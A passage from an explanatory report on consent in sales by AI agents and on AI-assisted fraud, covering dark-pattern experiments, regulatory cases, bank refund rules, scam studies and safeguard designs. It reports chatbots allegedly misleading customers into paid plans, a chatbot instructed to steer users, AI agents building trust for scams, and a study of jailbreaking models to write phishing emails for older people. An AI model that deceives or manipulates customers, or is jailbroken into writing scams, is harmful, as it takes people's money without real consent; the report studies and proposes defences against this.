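| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The aggressive dark patterns made people angry, but the mild ones more than doubled acceptance without doing so. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. A higher monthly price made no significant difference to acceptance among people who faced dark patterns, which suggests that many of them were not considering the price.

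A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding the cost in less visible text roughly doubled acceptance, from about 15% to 30%, and a trick question also increased it substantially. Messages urging people to act now had no measurable effect. JustAnswer's form resembles the hidden-cost version, and a chatbot states the prominent price.

These experiments do not measure what happens in conversation, because everyone in a group saw the same screens and nobody could ask a question. An agent could reduce the confusion by answering questions honestly, or add to it as Pearl allegedly did. Still, the strong effect of hidden costs suggests that an agent that can choose where the price appears need not be very persuasive to get users to agree to things they do not mean to agree to. Strahilevitz told NPR that dark patterns can be very profitable because some customers never notice the charges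 or do not ask for refunds promptly.

### Amazon, Adobe and Uber

Three larger cases concern screens and not chatbots, and each involves a different failure of consent.

The FTC's case against Amazon was mainly about consent that customers did not notice giving. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the FTC sued the company and three of its executives under the FTC Act and ROSCA, alleging that some shoppers who pressed a button to finish an order were not clearly warned that it would also enrol them in Prime, Amazon's subscription. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing the terms. The same reasoning would apply to an AI sales agent that asks for card details before explaining the plan.

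Amazon settled during the trial for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime. To reach people who had not meant to join, the settlement provided automatic refunds to customers who had signed up through certain pages and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve months. This test is rough, because it includes some people who joined on purpose and then forgot about Prime, and misses others who never meant to join but kept shopping and got free delivery. People in the second group had to file a claim, and could do so only if they had used fewer than ten benefits.

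Adobe's customers knew they were subscribing, but the government alleged that they did not know about a large fee for leaving in the first year, which Adobe had put in small print and behind links. Omar similarly misunderstood one important term, his one-year minimum. Adobe settled for $150 million in 2026, and the judge entered the order on 10 April.

In a pending case, the FTC alleges that Uber charged people for its Uber One subscription without their consent. One consumer reported being charged despite having no Uber account. Uber denies charging anyone without consent. In April 2026 a judge dismissed one part of one claim and let the rest of the case proceed. According to the FTC, 21 states and the District of Columbia have joined the suit.

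Two of the three cases ended in settlements, so they create little binding law on what counts as express informed consent. The JustAnswer case may produce the first ruling on whether a chatbot's message can invalidate that consent.

### The rise and fall of the click-to-cancel rule

The FTC tried to replace this case-by-case approach with a general rule, the "click-to-cancel" rule, which it adopted in October 2024. The rule covered sign-up as well as cancellation, and it applied to every medium, including phone calls and in-person sales. It would have required sellers to get clear consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the sale, and it would have barred them from misrepresenting any material fact while selling it.

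It also barred companies from making customers talk to a chatbot to cancel if they had signed up online without talking to one. This protection did not cover customers who had signed up through a chatbot, so a company like Omar's could have sent him back to the agent that sold him the plan.

The Eighth Circuit struck down the rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, days before most of it would have taken effect. According to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026), the FTC had not issued a preliminary regulatory analysis, which the law requires for rules with a large economic effect. The judges did not find the duties themselves unlawful. Their ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, a seller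 such as a book club announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer says no.

In March 2026 the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking with an advance notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the notice contains no draft text and that the FTC asks in it whether a new rule is necessary. But Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* takes the notice as a sign that the agency wants broad requirements for all media. Comments closed on 13 April, and the FTC does not appear to have proposed a text since.

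The FTC has continued to sue under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). On 2 October 2026, the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact-lens retailer, partly over how the retailer disclosed the way to cancel a refill subscription, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

The delay in replacing the FTC's click-to-cancel rule weakens consumer protection most in spoken sales. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) notes the FTC's view that ROSCA covers only internet transactions. Protection for someone sold a subscription by an AI agent over an ordinary phone line therefore depends on the telemarketing rule, which has exemptions, and the general ban on deception. A sale by a voice agent inside an app is more likely to fall under ROSCA, because it takes place over the internet even if the customer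 only speaks.

### California, the European Union and Britain

Other legislatures have gone further than Congress, and under some of their rules, consent obtained through misleading design has no legal effect. Most of these rules were written for screen interfaces, so how they apply to conversation varies.

| Rule | Typed persuasion | Spoken persuasion | Effect on the customer's yes |
|---|---|---|---|
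| California privacy law | Probably covered, for consent to data use | Probably covered, for consent to data use | It does not count as consent |
| California automatic renewal law | Covered, for subscriptions | Covered, for subscriptions | Goods sent without proper consent are a gift |
| EU order-button rule | Covered | Ordinary phone calls are not; voice agents in apps are uncertain | The order does not bind the consumer |
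| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Covered | Covered | The consumer can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Only on online platforms, with large exceptions | The same | None directly; the platform risks a fine |
| EU directive on distance financial services | Covered | Covered in online tools; less clear on ordinary calls | The consumer can ask for a human |
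| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Covered if significant harm is likely | The same | None directly; the company risks a fine |
| Britain's 2024 consumer act | Covered | Covered | Older rules let some consumers undo the contract |

California's privacy law has the plainest rule that design can invalidate consent. Under it, an agreement obtained through dark patterns "does not constitute consent". The law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, so lack of harmful intent is no defense. A chat window is probably an interface, but the provision applies only to personal data. If the storage chatbot had coaxed the woman into letting the company sell her data, her "ok" might have been invalid, but other laws would govern the same "ok" to a monthly charge.

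California's law on automatic renewals deals with speech directly. The seller must present the renewal terms close to the request for consent, or close in time to it if the offer is made by voice. An audio disclosure must be loud and slow enough to hear and understand easily. Since July 2025, the law has also banned information in the contract that contradicts or undermines the customer's consent. A company in JustAnswer's position could argue that a chatbot's message is not "in the contract", in which case the ban would not cover the messages that misled people.

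### What the European rules cover

The EU's order-button rule is the most useful one for someone who typed "ok" without meaning to buy. Even a seller that takes orders in a chat, without a button, must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that she will have to pay. Omar did not acknowledge this by answering "Yes please" to a question about staying online, so he would owe nothing. In a 2024 case about a service that recovers rent for tenants, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule even though the customer would have to pay only if a later condition was met. Sellers are therefore unlikely to avoid the rule by offering a free trial.

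If a customer presses a correctly labelled button because an agent lied to her, the button-labelling rule cannot help her. She has to rely on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling in any medium. Under the directive, as under the FTC's much the same approach, factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. Since 2022, member countries have also had to give individual consumers remedies, including the right to end the contract in some cases.

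The directive measures most practices against an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can still impair such a person's decisions. A consumer could therefore argue that an agent broke the law by exploiting a bias, even if it never lied, but would have to show that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision appreciably.

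Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform is a service that stores and publishes other people's content, such as a marketplace or a social network, so the article does not cover a shop's own support chat. Small companies are mostly exempt. The article also does not apply to practices already covered by data-protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the directive covers nearly everything a trader tells a consumer in order to sell. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly under this article, because its paid blue tick misled users about which accounts X had verified. The case did not concern consent to a charge.

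A newer directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since 19 June 2026, does mention chatbots. If a bank or insurer uses one to explain a product, the consumer has the right to ask for a human before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Firms must also avoid deceptive interfaces when selling these products. The right to a human would help someone who is confused or feels pressured, but it would do little for someone like Omar, who would not ask for one because he did not know he was making a contract.

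The same directive also changed the rules for other online sales. Where consumers have a right to withdraw, traders that make contracts through an online interface must now provide a clearly labelled function for doing so. This makes withdrawing easier for people who discover the purchase within the usual 14 days, but the woman with the photos noticed her charge after three weeks.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws aimed specifically at manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.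 A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

The ban applies to both text and speech, and financial harm counts. But the last condition, significant harm, rules out most of the sales discussed here. Few judges would say that an unwanted $12 plan, which adds up to $144 a year, significantly harms someone with an ordinary income. They might decide differently if the buyer could not pay her rent, or if an agent had talked her out of her savings. The article also mentions harm to a group of people, so a regulator could try adding up the losses. If an agent sold Omar's plan to 100,000 people who did not want it, they would lose $14.4 million in the first year. It remains uncertain whether many small losses can together amount to significant harm, but the question matters because penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

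The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover dark patterns and subscriptions. In its 2026 work programme, it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a text, so the act imposes no duties on sellers yet.

### Britain's direct fines

Britain left the EU before most of these laws, and has relied instead on a general ban on misleading and aggressive practices. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the ban applies whether a trader uses a screen, a text chat or a voice. As in the EU, true statements can be misleading if their overall presentation deceives. The larger change is that since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of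 its worldwide turnover, without going to court. In November 2025 the CMA opened its first cases under these powers, against eight companies. Some concern optional charges that customers had to opt out of.

The Act will also require subscription sellers to send a reminder before a free trial turns into a paid plan, and to give customers another chance to cancel at that point. A reminder would help people who never noticed the sale more than a better-worded offer would, because it reaches them after the conversation has ended and before they have paid. The government has delayed the start of these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

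An older right may matter more to an individual customer. Under regulations that the Act keeps in force for now, a consumer can undo a contract within 90 days if a misleading or aggressive practice was a significant factor in her decision to make it. She does not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive her, but the right does not cover misleading omissions. A British customer could get out of a plan if the agent had falsely told her that it was the cheapest available, but not if the agent had only failed to mention a cheaper one.

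## What happens when the agent works for a fraudster?

A British customer who undoes a contract can ask the company for her money back, but a right to cancel does very little for someone who has paid a fraudster, because she usually has nobody to ask. Attackers want the victim to act before she reconsiders or talks to a friend, whether by sending a payment, giving up a password or leaving a recorded approval that releases money. They have no interest in an enforceable contract. After that, the practical question is whether she or her bank bears the loss.

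Fraudsters who use AI agents rely on old methods. They pose as someone the victim has reason to trust, such as her bank, the police, a relative or a new friend, and then give her a reason to hurry or make her feel unkind for refusing. An AI agent can keep this up for a long time, in many languages and with many people at once. Attackers can also manipulate an AI assistant that the victim already trusts into asking her to approve something harmful.

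### Can people hear that a voice is synthetic?

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short clips to 22 Americans. Each clip was the opening of a scam call about a bank, a tax bill, a lottery or a prize. Two men recorded half of the clips, and software generated the other half from the same scripts, including every "um".

The listeners identified 37.5% of the clips correctly, while guessing would have scored 50%. But the researchers counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the listeners were not necessarily worse than chance. They called synthetic voices synthetic about as often as they called human voices synthetic, which is better evidence that they could barely tell the two apart. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common answer for five of the eight human ones. People treated pauses,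 stumbles and emotion as signs of a real person, but the synthetic clips had those too. The nine listeners with cybersecurity training got about 40% right.

This was a small study with only two synthetic voices, neither of which imitated anyone the listeners knew. Every clip came from a scam script, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a scam. That ability matters more than recognising a synthetic voice, because a human fraudster is just as dangerous. Still, people bought far less when a sales chatbot told them at the start of a call that it was a machine, and an attacker's agent will not tell them.

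### Trust, small favours and clicks

In a romance-investment scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them to a fake investment site. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of trafficking. The researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

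In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, which is scripted text work that an AI agent could do. But no interviewee described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. Interviewees also said that senior staff take over to get the victim's money because they don't trust less skilled staff with that step.

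The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed that both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) agreed when the human asked. The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages.

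The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. But the AI agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may simply have preferred one of them.

These volunteers thought they had made a friend. That may explain why the result seems to conflict with the debt-collection experiment, in which borrowers made fewer promises to an AI caller that they could easily hear was a machine. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Some had become suspicious during the week but had accepted an excuse.

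*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. The researchers sent 268 messages, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. This shows that AI-written messages can work on some people, even when they may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study. The study did not compare these emails with ones written by humans, so it does not show that AI made the scam more effective.

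Installing a free app or clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Gressel and colleagues warn against reading their 46% as a prediction of financial loss, and ethics rules prevent researchers from running the experiment that would measure it. Even after someone clicks, a bank can still stop the payment. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

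### Why it matters who sends the money

In another invented example, an attacker's AI agent calls Grace and says in a calm voice that it is from her bank's fraud team. It tells her that criminals are about to empty her account, and she believes it. She might then read out a code that the bank has just texted her, which the attacker uses to send $5,000 from her account. Or she might send the $5,000 herself, to an account that the agent describes as safe.

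Grace believes the same false story in both versions, but payment law treats them differently. If the attacker sends the money, the payment is *unauthorised*, because Grace did not make or approve it. If Grace sends it, the payment is *authorised*, even though she was deceived. Her bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment, but whether it has to refund an authorised one depends on the country.

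As in contract law, the outward sign counts because the other side cannot see what the customer believes. A bank is also responsible for keeping thieves out of its systems. But banks do see quite a lot, which weakens this argument. They can spot a payment that is unusual for the customer, and the fraudster, or someone helping him, is a customer of the bank that receives the money.

### The United States

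Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from American bank accounts, treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that this includes a transfer by a fraudster who posed as the bank and tricked the consumer into revealing a login or a texted code. The bank cannot use her carelessness as a reason to make her bear more of the loss.

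If Grace read out the code, she would therefore lose at most $50, provided she told the bank within two business days of learning about the theft. The limit would rise to $500 if she took longer, and she could lose more if she did not report the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending her statement. If she sent the money herself, the transfer would not count as unauthorised, so Regulation E would give her no right to a refund, though her bank could still choose to help her.

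### Britain

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims in Grace's position, even if the victims sent the money themselves. The victim's bank and the receiving bank share the cost, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). This gives both banks a reason to stop the payment.

The scheme covers consumers, small businesses and small charities that make payments within the UK over Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday bank transfers. It does not cover international payments or ordinary disputes, such as one with a builder over poor work. Banks can deduct £100 from a claim and do not have to refund more than £85,000. They can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability left her less able to protect herself.

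Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, over the scheme's first 18 months, to March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which set up the scheme. They closed 82% of claims within five business days. The 88% excludes about 137,000 of the about 438,300 claims consumers reported, because those claims fell outside the scheme.

Critics of refund schemes worry that people will be less careful if they know they will get their money back. The regulator sees no sign of this, because banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. However, people could become somewhat less careful without reaching gross negligence, and the rejection rate would not capture that, so total losses are better evidence. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, which the regulator commissioned, found that losses to these scams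 over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the scheme began. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. If refunds had made people much more careless, losses should have risen. Some fraud may have moved to payments outside the scheme, which these figures would not include.

### The European Union

EU banks must already refund unauthorised payments, and in October 2026 the EU's highest court strengthened customers' right to those refunds. *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) describes a Polish woman who was selling something online. A fraudster posing as a buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the fraudster then transferred about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

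The court held that the bank had to refund her first, by the end of the next business day, and could then try to recover the money by proving that she had been grossly negligent. A bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The order matters because many customers would never sue a bank over €700.

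EU law does not yet give victims a general right to a refund for payments they send themselves. A new Payment Services Regulation would create a refund right for one kind of scam, in which a fraudster poses as the victim's bank. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the right would apply only if the fraudster used "communication channels attributed to" the bank, for example by making a call that shows the bank's number. The victim would have to report the fraud to the police and promptly tell her bank, which would then have 15 business days to refund her in full or explain its refusal. The bank could refuse only if it had objectively justified reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence.

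The regulation is not yet law. The member governments approved it by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), and a committee of the European Parliament backed it on 1 December 2026. The full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so Grace could not rely on them before the autumn of 2028.

The table shows what would happen to Grace's 5,000 dollars, pounds or euros. In the last column, the voice on the phone instead imitates her nephew and asks for help in an emergency.

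| Rules | The attacker sends the money, using Grace's code | Grace sends it to her "bank" | Grace sends it to her "nephew" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | She gets back at least $4,950 if she reports it promptly | No right to a refund | No right to a refund |
| Britain | She gets back at least £4,965, unless she was grossly negligent | She gets back £4,900 or £5,000, unless an exception applies | The same |
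| EU, current rules | She gets €5,000 back quickly, but may have to repay it if the bank proves gross negligence | No general EU right to a refund | No general EU right to a refund |
| EU, new rules | She gets her money back, because the payment is unauthorised | She gets back €5,000 if she reports it to the bank and the police | Usually no right to a refund |

The new EU rules will protect Grace if an AI agent poses as her bank, but not if it poses as her nephew. This distinction makes some sense, because banks and phone companies can do more to stop criminals from imitating a bank's number than from imitating a relative. But Grace understood the payment to her "nephew" no better than the one to her "bank", and the attacker would get €5,000 either way.

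She might have another way to get a refund. An introductory passage in the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), states that a bank should refund a fraudulent payment in full if it failed to monitor transactions as the regulation requires. This applies to more than fake bank calls, so it could help the victim of a fake nephew if her bank ignored an obviously unusual payment. Banks could also recover the cost of refunds from online platforms that knew they were hosting fraudulent content and did not remove it promptly.

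Some payments are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. Suppose the attacker sets up a transfer and the bank's app asks Grace to approve it. The voice tells her that pressing "approve" will *block* the transfer, so she presses it. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment that a fraudster initiates counts as unauthorised, which would help her. But the bank's record shows that she approved the payment from her own phone, so the bank could argue that she authorised it. Of all payment frauds, this kind is the most similar to Omar's conversation with his broadband company.

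### Cloned voices and the recorded "yes"

Attackers can use a cloned voice in two ways, with different legal results. If they clone a relative's voice to deceive Grace, she sends the money herself, so the payment is authorised. If they clone Grace's own voice to deceive her bank, the payment is unauthorised because she never consented to it. She may not even know about the call. She would then have difficulty persuading the bank that the voice on its recording was not hers.

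In 2017, the FCC warned the public about a simpler trick, in which a caller asks, "Can you hear me?", records the answer "yes", and later uses it to claim that the person agreed to a charge. People did receive calls that opened this way, but there appears to be no well-documented case in which a recorded "yes" was enough by itself to charge someone.

It is also hard to see how the trick would work. A caller who has no account to charge cannot do much with a recorded "yes". A dishonest company that already holds someone's payment details, or can add charges to their phone bill, can take the money without a recording. The recording becomes useful afterwards, when the customer complains and the company needs something that looks like proof. Even then, a lone "yes" would not satisfy the American rules on recorded authorisation.

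It may have happened even though no cases are documented, because someone who finds a strange charge on her statement may never learn what recording the company has. But avoiding the word "yes" on the phone would give her little protection, especially now that software can generate a "yes" in her voice. She would do better to check her statements and dispute charges she does not recognise, because refund rights often depend on reporting them in time.

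### Warnings during the call

AI can warn a victim during a scam call, while she still has her money. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, trained AI models on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. The models detect signs of a scam and predict what the caller will say next. If the caller then says it, the victim has a strong reason to believe the warning.

The researchers played a scripted scam call to 98 people. One group got no warning, another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and the third saw predictions throughout the call. Participants rated how suspicious they were at each of five stages. The table gives the average scores.

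| Stage of the call | No warning | One warning, at stage 4 | Warnings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller describes a criminal case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. The caller links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. The caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. The caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. The caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

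The three groups differed significantly only at stages 4 and 5 of the call. Kim and colleagues conclude that continuous warnings work better than a single alert, which over the whole call did not differ significantly from no warning. But the single alert appeared only at stage 4, so it could not have affected the first three stages. Once it appeared, that group was almost as suspicious as the group warned throughout. The results support warning people when a caller asks about their money, but give little reason to think that the earlier warnings added much.

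Suspicion is also different from refusing to pay. The researchers had told everyone that the caller might be a scammer, no one had money at stake, and participants listened to a script instead of talking to someone who could argue back. On a real call, the attacker could tell the victim to expect a warning and give her a reason to ignore it.

False alarms are another problem, because people stop paying attention to a system that often raises them. The best trained model correctly classified 98% of the conversations in a test that mixed scams with genuine police calls, compared with 90% for a version of ChatGPT without special training. Nearly all of the ChatGPT model's mistakes were false alarms. A phone that monitored every call would have to classify a much wider variety of innocent conversations than the test did.

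Scams that begin with friendly conversation are harder to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated conversations from the early stages of romance-investment scams. The filters flagged some of them, but only because they misclassified innocent remarks, such as a joke about awkwardness that one filter labeled as harassment. Such a conversation may contain nothing suspicious for weeks, until someone mentions an investment.

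A delay can help even if nobody has detected the scam. Under the new EU regulation, customers will be able to set their spending limits, and if they raise a limit by phone or in an app, the change will take effect only after four hours by default. They can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also delayed. An attacker who persuades Grace to raise her limit would have to keep her convinced for four hours, and in that time she could ring her bank or her real nephew.

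## Which designs make a yes more likely to be meant?

A four-hour delay on raising a spending limit could protect Grace because the voice on the phone cannot persuade the bank to waive it. Ordinary sales need similar protection. In Omar's chat, one agent made the offer, interpreted his answer and kept the record. The most promising safeguards take some of those jobs away from the sales agent.

### A confirmation screen that the agent cannot write

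When an agent offers something for sale, the chat could pause while ordinary checkout software shows a separate screen. The screen would list the product, today's price, any later charges, the minimum term and the card to be charged, using figures from the company's price list. The agent could open this screen but not change its text, and nothing the customer typed in the chat would count as an order.

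This design mainly prevents unnoticed consent. Omar would have found out that he was buying something. It also reduces misunderstanding if the terms are easy to see, unlike the hidden costs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. But it does little about pressure, because a customer who believes her photos are about to vanish will probably press the button anyway.

The screen should cover the chat, and the agent should stop talking while the screen is open. Otherwise the chat could contradict the terms on the screen, as JustAnswer's allegedly did. A button can also be too easy to press. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, settled an FTC case in 2022 over allegations that players, many of them children, had made unintended purchases by pressing a single button (Dickinson, 2026, *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*).

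People also stop reading screens they see too often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people grew used to repeated warnings, although changing how the warnings looked slowed this down. A company should therefore show the screen before customers spend money, but not before trivial steps. The paper also cites a study in which security prompts that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A checkout could similarly keep the "Buy" button inactive until the customer taps the price.

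The timing of an offer also matters. Brain-imaging research suggests that people are more likely to disregard a message that interrupts a task than one that arrives at a quieter moment, so Omar's company should finish helping him with his router before it offers him anything.

### Asking for more than a yes

Someone on a phone call has no screen to look at, so a voice agent has to repeat the price, the account and the date of the first payment just before it asks for a decision. This gives someone who missed the terms a second chance to hear them. But hearing the details may not be enough, as the telemarketing firm found when its callers read card digits aloud.

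A stronger design requires a reply that a customer could not give by accident in ordinary conversation. The agent would never treat "ok", "perfect" or "yes please" as an order. It would ask, "How much will you pay each month?" and place the order only if the customer gave the right figure. A customer who misunderstood might answer "nothing, it's free", and one who thought he was confirming a time would ask what the agent was talking about. Either reply would reveal the misunderstanding before it cost the customer anything.

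An open question is better than asking customers to say a set phrase such as "I agree to pay", because people can repeat a phrase without understanding it, as Mirrawana probably did with "All clear". Asking customers to state the price is also safer than asking for card digits, which some American phone sales require, because people who get used to reading out numbers from their cards and phones are easier to defraud.

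No published experiment appears to have tested this design with AI agents. Omar could say "twelve dollars" and still miss the one-year minimum, so a long commitment would need its own question. Such questions would be too annoying for a small purchase like a coffee. They also don't help a customer who knows the price but feels unable to refuse.

Companies will object that they would lose sales, and they probably would, as the telemarketing firm and JustAnswer both found. But sales figures alone don't show how many of the lost customers wanted the product. Dickinson gives the extreme example of a company that swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons for joining a marketing list, so that more people join, but only because they are confused. A company that compares two designs should therefore count early cancellations and complaints as well as sales. Otherwise it may choose the more confusing design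 without realising why it performs better.

### Confirming through a second channel

The company could instead end the chat without a sale and send the offer to the customer's phone or banking app. The order would go through only if she accepted it there. This is the most direct protection against orders the customer never agreed to, because the agent could not create one by misreading a reply or writing a false log entry. It would also help someone who said yes only to end an awkward conversation, since she could ignore the message in private.

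The protection depends on what the message contains and when the customer reads it. If the button in Grace's banking app had read "Send $5,000 to J. Smith" instead of "approve", she would have been less likely to believe it blocked a transfer. A sales agent could stay on the line and coach the customer through the message, so the company should send it only after the conversation ends.

### A warning at the moment of steering

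All of these designs apply when the customer is about to pay, and by then the agent may have been steering her for ten minutes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a warning that appears earlier, during the chat. Their AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog shown beside the chat, and a separate AI model reads each message. If the model detects a manipulative pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user to reconsider the exchange.

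The chatbot had instructions to manipulate participants at five points in the trip-planning task and five in the presentation task. In one case, it praised one hotel warmly and gave only a single flat sentence to another that was cheaper and had better reviews. The researchers randomly divided the 150 participants into five groups of 30.

| Help that participants received | Steered recommendations they followed | Manipulative messages they flagged |
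|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings during the chat, which they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings during the chat, which they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount, 18 percentage points. Among people who saw these warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people who had no help. The researchers had expected warnings that required a written answer to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced over-reliance on AI in some simpler tasks.

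The other three forms of help may still have some effect. The experiment had 30 people in each group, so it could easily miss a moderate effect, and both briefed groups followed about 12 points less of the advice than people without help. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment also does not show that requiring an answer makes a warning worse.

The warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages. Afterwards, people who had received warnings did not report noticing significantly more manipulation than the others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a brief warning works through a quick, intuitive reaction, while writing an answer uses up attention that people need for judging the advice. They did not measure attention, so this is a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that people saw no reason to make an extra click to report a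 message the dog had just barked at. Someone can also compare two hotels' reviews and choose the better one without deciding that the chatbot was manipulative.

The experiment has other limits. Nobody had to pay for the worse hotel, so participants had less reason to be careful than real customers. At the last step of each task, participants left 18% of decisions unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resisting the advice. The published results cover only recommendations the chatbot was steering people towards, so we can't tell whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

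That matters because the dog often barked at harmless messages. In the group that could dismiss the warnings, it barked about four times per person at points where the script called for no manipulation. Human coders checked a sample of the messages at those points and found manipulation in only 2%, so most of these warnings were probably false alarms. People put up with them for half an hour, but over several months they might learn to ignore the dog.

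It is also unclear who would provide such a tool. A company has little reason to install one that warns users about its own sales agent, so users would probably have to get it from someone else, for example as a browser extension. The tool would read all their chats, which 82% of people in one survey regarded as sensitive. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it should run on the user's device. They also want independent audits, because a tool that changes people's choices without their noticing could itself be used to manipulate them.

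### Time to change one's mind

A cooling-off period lets customers cancel after the conversation has ended. It is one of the few safeguards that can help with pressure, because they can reconsider without the agent present. But few buyers seem to use one. American rules give people three business days to cancel many purchases from sellers who visit their homes. Law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses covered by such rules and reported in 2014 that few of their customers cancelled.

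A low cancellation rate may mean that most buyers are happy, or that they have forgotten they can cancel, dread the effort or blame themselves for agreeing. The timing of the free-trial cancellations in Minnesota suggests that people respond more to seeing a charge than to being told during the sale that they can cancel.

A company could therefore start the service at once but wait a day or two before taking the first payment. In the meantime, it would send a message with the price and a cancel button that works without a phone call or another chat.

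Delays inconvenience people who meant to buy. Some customers would also use a service for a day and then cancel, but the company could charge them for that day. A delay is harder to justify for something the customer needs immediately and cannot return, such as a train ticket, so a clear confirmation screen matters more for those purchases.

### Keeping the whole conversation

Companies should keep a record of every message, what was on the customer's screen when she replied, the instructions the agent was following and how the software classified her answer. A complete record would reveal if she never said yes, or if she said yes to a different question. The company should also send her a copy.

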